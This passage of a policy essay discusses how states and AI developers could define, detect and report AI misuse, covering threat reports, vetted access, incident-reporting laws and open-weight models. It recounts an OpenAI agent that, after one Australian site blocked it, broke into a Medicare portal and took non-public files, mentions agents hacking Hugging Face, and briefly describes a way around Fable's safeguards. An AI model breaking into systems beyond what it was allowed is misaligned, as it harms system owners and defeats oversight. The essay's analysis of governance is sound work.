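State espionage is an even less promising subject for agreement, because the governments that would have to agree on a ban all spy. The 2015 US–China pledge did not cover ordinary spying, the UN norms don't prohibit it, and the current bilateral talks have concentrated on non-state actors. The United States and China might extend the 2015 wording to say that theft for commercial advantage is wrong with or without AI. But that would give little help in judging the 2025 campaign, because investigators would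 still have to find out who used any files stolen from companies.

China's framework also lists foreign export controls as an AI risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The United States won't accept a definition that treats its chip policy as a threat to AI safety. Zhao points out that the framework is guidance, so China could drop this item from a joint text without changing its laws.

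### The case for vague terms

Some diplomats would rather leave "misuse" undefined. A vague term lets rivals sign the same text and start working together, as "ICTs" did in the UN cyber talks. It also goes out of date more slowly than a number or a list, and gives attackers fewer gaps to exploit. The safety institutes' joint statement takes this approach by leaving risk areas open and letting members apply the assessments flexibly. This is sensible for technical cooperation, because signatories can begin comparing methods without first agreeing on what to forbid or deciding whether a test result was a crime.

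A norm against misuse needs a precise definition, because a victim must be able to accuse someone of breaking it, and a vague rule makes a breach easy to deny. Vague terms also appeal to governments that want to punish critics at home, as some have done with broad definitions of terrorism.

The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's website, suggests that drafters first describe behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that clearly isn't, then gradually narrow the grey area between them using particular cases. It acknowledges that some terms will be difficult to define. A system "unduly" increasing its power could mean many things, whereas a system copying itself without approval is easier to recognise. The essay also separates what people may do with AI from what AI systems must never do, so the hospital attack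 and the Hugging Face breach would fall under different rules.

Governments could agree that helping a terrorist make a nerve agent always counts as misuse, and that helping a hospital test its own defences with permission never does. They could then discuss real cases once a year and publish the ones they agree on. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably stay off the published list for a long time, but governments could still use the list without it.

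## What private ownership changes

Even if governments agreed on which cases count as misuse, they would still have to find out when a new case occurred. With a hosted model, the developer usually finds out first, and often nobody else can stop the user in time. A state that signs a norm against AI misuse therefore promises conduct it does not directly control.

### What only the developer can see and do

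While the criminal in the hospital example prepares his attack, his own government can see at most an encrypted connection to a foreign company, and the hospital sees nothing. The developer can read his requests, check which networks his agent probed, and look for other accounts that used the same payment card. It can then close the accounts, make the model refuse similar requests from everyone, and warn the hospital.

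Developers don't always have the records. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the developer keeps none. When customers use a model through another firm's cloud service, that firm may hold the records instead. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its Fable 5 model so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this requirement had "real costs" for its relations with customers.

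It is also hard to pick out a criminal among ordinary users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles 10 million conversations about computer security in a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Its software catches 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Then

chance that a flagged conversation is malicious = 90 ÷ (90 + 99,999) = 0.09 per cent

If the company sent every flag to the police, more than 999 in every 1,000 would concern innocent people. Suppose it then checks each flagged account's history, and this second check keeps 90 per cent of the true cases but only 0.1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 81 true cases and about 100 false ones, few enough for people to read. A government could not easily take over the second check, because the company holds the histories.

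### Threat reports and vetted access

Much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues, for example, rely on companies' security analyses for evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms. The company closed the criminal's accounts, built a tool to detect similar behaviour and gave technical details to the authorities. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024.

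These reports are useful to defenders, but each company chooses which cases to publish, and a report about catching criminals is good publicity. Outsiders can't tell how many abusers the company missed.

A careful attacker can divide the work among several companies' models, much as a customer can divide a DNA order among suppliers. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, flaws in their safeguards and worrying capabilities. If one company closes the hospital attacker's account, it can now tell the others what to look for. But all the members were then American, and the public can't see what they share.

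Companies have begun to choose in advance who can use their strongest hacking capabilities. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving its Mythos model to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, is open to companies and to individuals who verify their identity. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes both programmes as combining identity checks with monitoring and the power to revoke access. An engineer who protects a small hospital might qualify for OpenAI's programme without being invited to Anthropic's.

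Each company decides alone who counts as a trusted user, when to suspend one, how long to keep records, which requests to refuse and, usually, whether to tell the police. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI large language models* lists an allegation about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's violent conversations with ChatGPT, and the company had closed the account months earlier, but it allegedly did not alert the Canadian police. OpenAI said it had not seen a credible and imminent plan. A lower threshold for reporting might have helped here, but it would also send the police many more innocent people's conversations, and some governments would use such reports to find dissidents.

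### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was an accident rather than misuse, because nobody had told the agent to do it, but a victim of misuse would have depended on OpenAI in the same way.

The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After another Australian agency's website blocked its access to some non-public data, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The government says the agent took no personal information. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

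| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw that the agent used | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
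| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It then waited about four more weeks before notifying Australian officials. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Australian officials then added to the delay by taking more than a week to tell the prime minister's office.

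Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email, the breach "might not have been discovered". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that government systems had failed to detect it. Even after the email, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

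Other victims were in a similar position. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI also knew about an incident in Germany for weeks before discussing it publicly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Anthropic may well be right, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search.

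OpenAI now says it will notify victims before it fully understands an incident, and it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If it had followed a 48-hour rule in August, the Australian government would have heard about the Medicare breach 27 days sooner, but still 56 days after it happened. Companies would therefore need a duty to look for incidents as well as a duty to notify. They would also need to know whom to call. The UN's directory of contacts won't help them much, since it exists for governments to reach one another.

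OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that notifying victims was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that reporting would become mandatory. Under the softer published recommendation, the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* reports that Albanese gave no start date and that a bill should reach parliament in early 2027.

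The plan includes a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against breaking into computers. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

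### How one American order shut two models worldwide

On 12 June 2026, a week before the Medicare breach, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. DW reported that Fable 5 was widely available, while Mythos 5 was mostly limited to vetted organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the letter came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, and calls the order unprecedented.

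Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

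The United States can evidently stop a model's use worldwide within hours, so it could carry out a promise to cut off foreign abusers. But it could not single out those abusers, because it lacked the developer's records and the developer had no way to sort its users. The order also targeted nationality instead of conduct. As written, it would have cut off foreigners who had done nothing wrong and let American criminals keep their access.

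Other governments had no say in this. A foreign hospital that used Fable to find flaws in its systems lost access without notice and had no obvious way to appeal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such checks would make the next order less disruptive, but Washington might then find it easier to issue one.

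### One attack and four states

The Montreux Document divided responsibility for private security firms among three states. AI misuse can involve four. Suppose a man in Chile pays for an American company's model, which runs in a data centre in Finland, and uses it to shut down a hospital in Kenya. The duties might be divided like this:

| State | Before the attack | Once somebody detects it |
|---|---|---|
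| United States, the developer's home state | Require the company to keep records, look for abuse and report serious cases | Make sure the company closes the account, preserves the evidence and warns Kenya |
| Finland, the hosting state | Require data centres to know who rents their machines | Preserve any server records and answer lawful requests quickly |
| Chile, the user's state | Make the attack a crime and train police to investigate it | Find the man, then prosecute or extradite him |
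| Kenya, the victim's state | Help hospitals to protect themselves and name a contact who answers at night | Restore the service and send technical evidence to the others |

The company should warn the hospital and Kenya's contact directly, without waiting for diplomats. It can tell the American government at the same time. Formal requests for evidence between countries often take months, so the company should preserve its records before a request arrives.

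Finland's share is the smallest because the owner of a data centre generally can't read what its customers' models are doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes audits of the largest data centres. In one version, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects customers' privacy. Such an audit could reveal a secret training run, but not what the man in Chile is doing, because he is using a finished model that the company has declared.

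Belfield would also have home states require companies to give notice of large training runs, protect their models from theft and share test results. He thinks this is practical because a regulator would need to watch only five to ten very large companies. But he concedes that his plans would be less compelling if developers found much more efficient ways to train models; training efficiency has kept improving. The duties he proposes mostly apply before release, so a home state would need further rules on monitoring customers.

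The company's home state matters most when the user's state won't cooperate. If Chile sheltered the user, the United States could not arrest him there, but it could still make the company close his account. In ordinary ransomware cases, a second government rarely has that much control over the attacker's tools.

### What due diligence would require

The nearest legal basis for this division is due diligence, a state's duty to act against harm from its own territory, which came up in the UN cyber talks. Its best-known source is the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice's first. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

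Chile's position is fairly simple. Once Kenya sends credible evidence, Chile knows that somebody on its territory is attacking a hospital, and it should investigate as far as its police are able. The American position is much less certain, partly because states disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace at all. Most states recognise it, but the United States and Britain both said in 2021 that they had not seen enough state practice to establish it as a general legal rule there. The United States, which hosts most of the leading AI companies, therefore treats it as voluntary.

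It is also unclear which country's territory the harm came from. The man typed in Chile, the model ran in Finland, and the company's engineers work in California. Kenya could argue that the harm arose partly from American territory because the company controlled the model from there. The United States could reply that no part of the attack passed through its territory. Lawyers have long disagreed about how far a state must control what its companies do abroad, and no court has decided a case like this involving an AI model.

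A state must also know about the harm, or on some readings ought to have known. A private company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. If the developer had read the man's requests but told no official, the United States could truthfully say that it did not know. This discourages governments from requiring companies to report misuse, because a government that does so will know more and therefore have more obligations.

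Finally, what counts as "reasonable steps" depends on what a state can do. After the June order, the United States would struggle to claim that it cannot restrict a foreign user's access. But it could fairly argue that it should not have to shut down a model for everyone to stop one person. A voluntary norm could list the expected steps, such as preserving records and closing an account, without settling whether international law already requires them.

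### How pledges gain legal force

National law can turn some of these expectations into duties for companies. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to write it into law. The laws differ in what companies must report and how quickly.

| Law | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, up to 15 for some other harms | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
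| California's frontier AI law | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, but California's has the most direct effect on voluntary pledges. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and lets the state fine them for not following it. A company that promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking skill therefore risks a fine if it skips a test.

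But the attack on the Kenyan hospital might not count under California's law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The European deadline for critical infrastructure fits the case better. Both laws require the company to report to a regulator, but neither clearly requires it to warn a victim abroad. The American state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

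Consumer protection law is another route to enforcement. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The Cato Institute points out that the commission could treat the White House commitment of September 2026 the same way, because the companies made it publicly. The case would be simple if a company falsely announced that an independent auditor checked its controls. But if it promised "robust" controls, the commission would first have to decide what that meant. The threat of enforcement may therefore lead company lawyers to write vaguer promises.

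Cato also worries that the White House commitment sets no limits on the government. It is unclear whether a good audit would protect a company, or whether officials could bypass the courts and use export controls to ban models from the market, as they did with Anthropic's.

Governments can also write safeguards into their contracts, as the State Department did for embassy guards. AI companies want public business, and a ministry could refuse to buy a model from a developer that won't report incidents. But purchasing power can also weaken a norm on misuse, because a large customer may want fewer restrictions than the seller does. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Cato regards that dispute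 as proof that broad executive discretion is "ripe for abuse".

### Open-weight models

None of these measures works the same way for an open-weight model, which no company can monitor or recall. If the man in Chile ran one on his own computers, the developer's home state could do almost nothing after the attack began, and there would be no hosting state. Chile and Kenya would have to rely on ordinary police work and better defences.

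There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine a model directly, companies can adapt it cheaply, and a hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patients' records to a foreign firm. Countries without a leading developer also get a technology that no foreign government can switch off. The June shutdown strengthened this last argument, because such an order would not have stopped people from using models they had already downloaded.

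The risk depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and estimates differ. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average, based on a combined index of benchmarks. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's V4, a leading Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the American frontier. The centre has an interest in showing an American lead, but some of its tests are not public, so developers can't easily prepare for them. Neither estimate measures how much the models would help a criminal.

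The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a limited time to prepare. Suppose a closed model can find flaws in hospital software, its developer limits access to vetted defenders, and hospitals need six months to repair the flaws found. If open-weight models catch up after eight months, the hospitals finish two months early, but if they catch up after three, criminals have three months to attack hospitals that are still unprotected. Vetted access can therefore delay misuse, but probably not for long.

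Rules for open-weight models have to work mainly before release. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose paper Biometric Update summarises, argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anybody commits an offence. He would require developers to notify a regulator confidentially and to assess and reduce the risk, but only when a model has a serious hacking capability and the systems it could attack are foreseeably exposed. That would exempt most small developers. Tests of open-weight models should also cover versions with their safeguards removed, because users will remove them.

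Some control over open-weight models remains after release. Many people can't afford machines that can run the largest models, so they rent them from cloud companies, which can close accounts. Websites that distribute model weights can remove versions altered for crime. These steps would stop careless abusers more often than determined ones. A norm that excluded open-weight models would be easier to carry out, but criminals would know to use those models.

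### Should companies sign?

Governments could ask companies to sign a norm alongside them, as France did with the Paris Call. The companies hold the records and control the accounts, so their own promise is more useful to a victim than a government's promise about them. Company engineers also know which duties are practical. A drafter might, for example, require a full account of an incident within a day, when a partial warning by then and details later would be more realistic.

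One objection is that companies would shape their own rules. They could press for definitions that leave out their own accidents, or for audits that only large firms can afford. Cato notes that smaller companies took no part when the leading ones agreed to the White House commitment, and that a new developer might ignore it. Countries without a leading developer also took no part. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries have called for negotiations on a UN convention, which Singapore proposed in September. They did so partly because countries without a leading developer are putting AI into public services without any say in how developers build or release it. Sam Altman of OpenAI also told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

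A company's signature can't replace its home state's. Suppose Anthropic had promised to send foreign hospitals evidence of any attack on them. If the US government then forbade it to send technical data abroad, Anthropic would have to break its promise. So the home state would also need to promise not to block such warnings.

The best arrangement is probably to divide the text. Governments would define misuse and decide which harms are serious, after hearing from companies, victims and independent experts in public. Companies would sign a separate set of working promises:

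- keep usage records for a stated period;
- warn victims within 48 hours of having good reason to suspect an attack;
- maintain a contact who can answer a foreign government at any hour;
- let an independent auditor check all of this.

Private security firms accepted a similar combination of promises and outside checks. AI companies would still influence how the norm worked in practice, but they could not decide what counted as breaking it. Small developers could share a contact and an auditor so the cost of signing would not keep them out.
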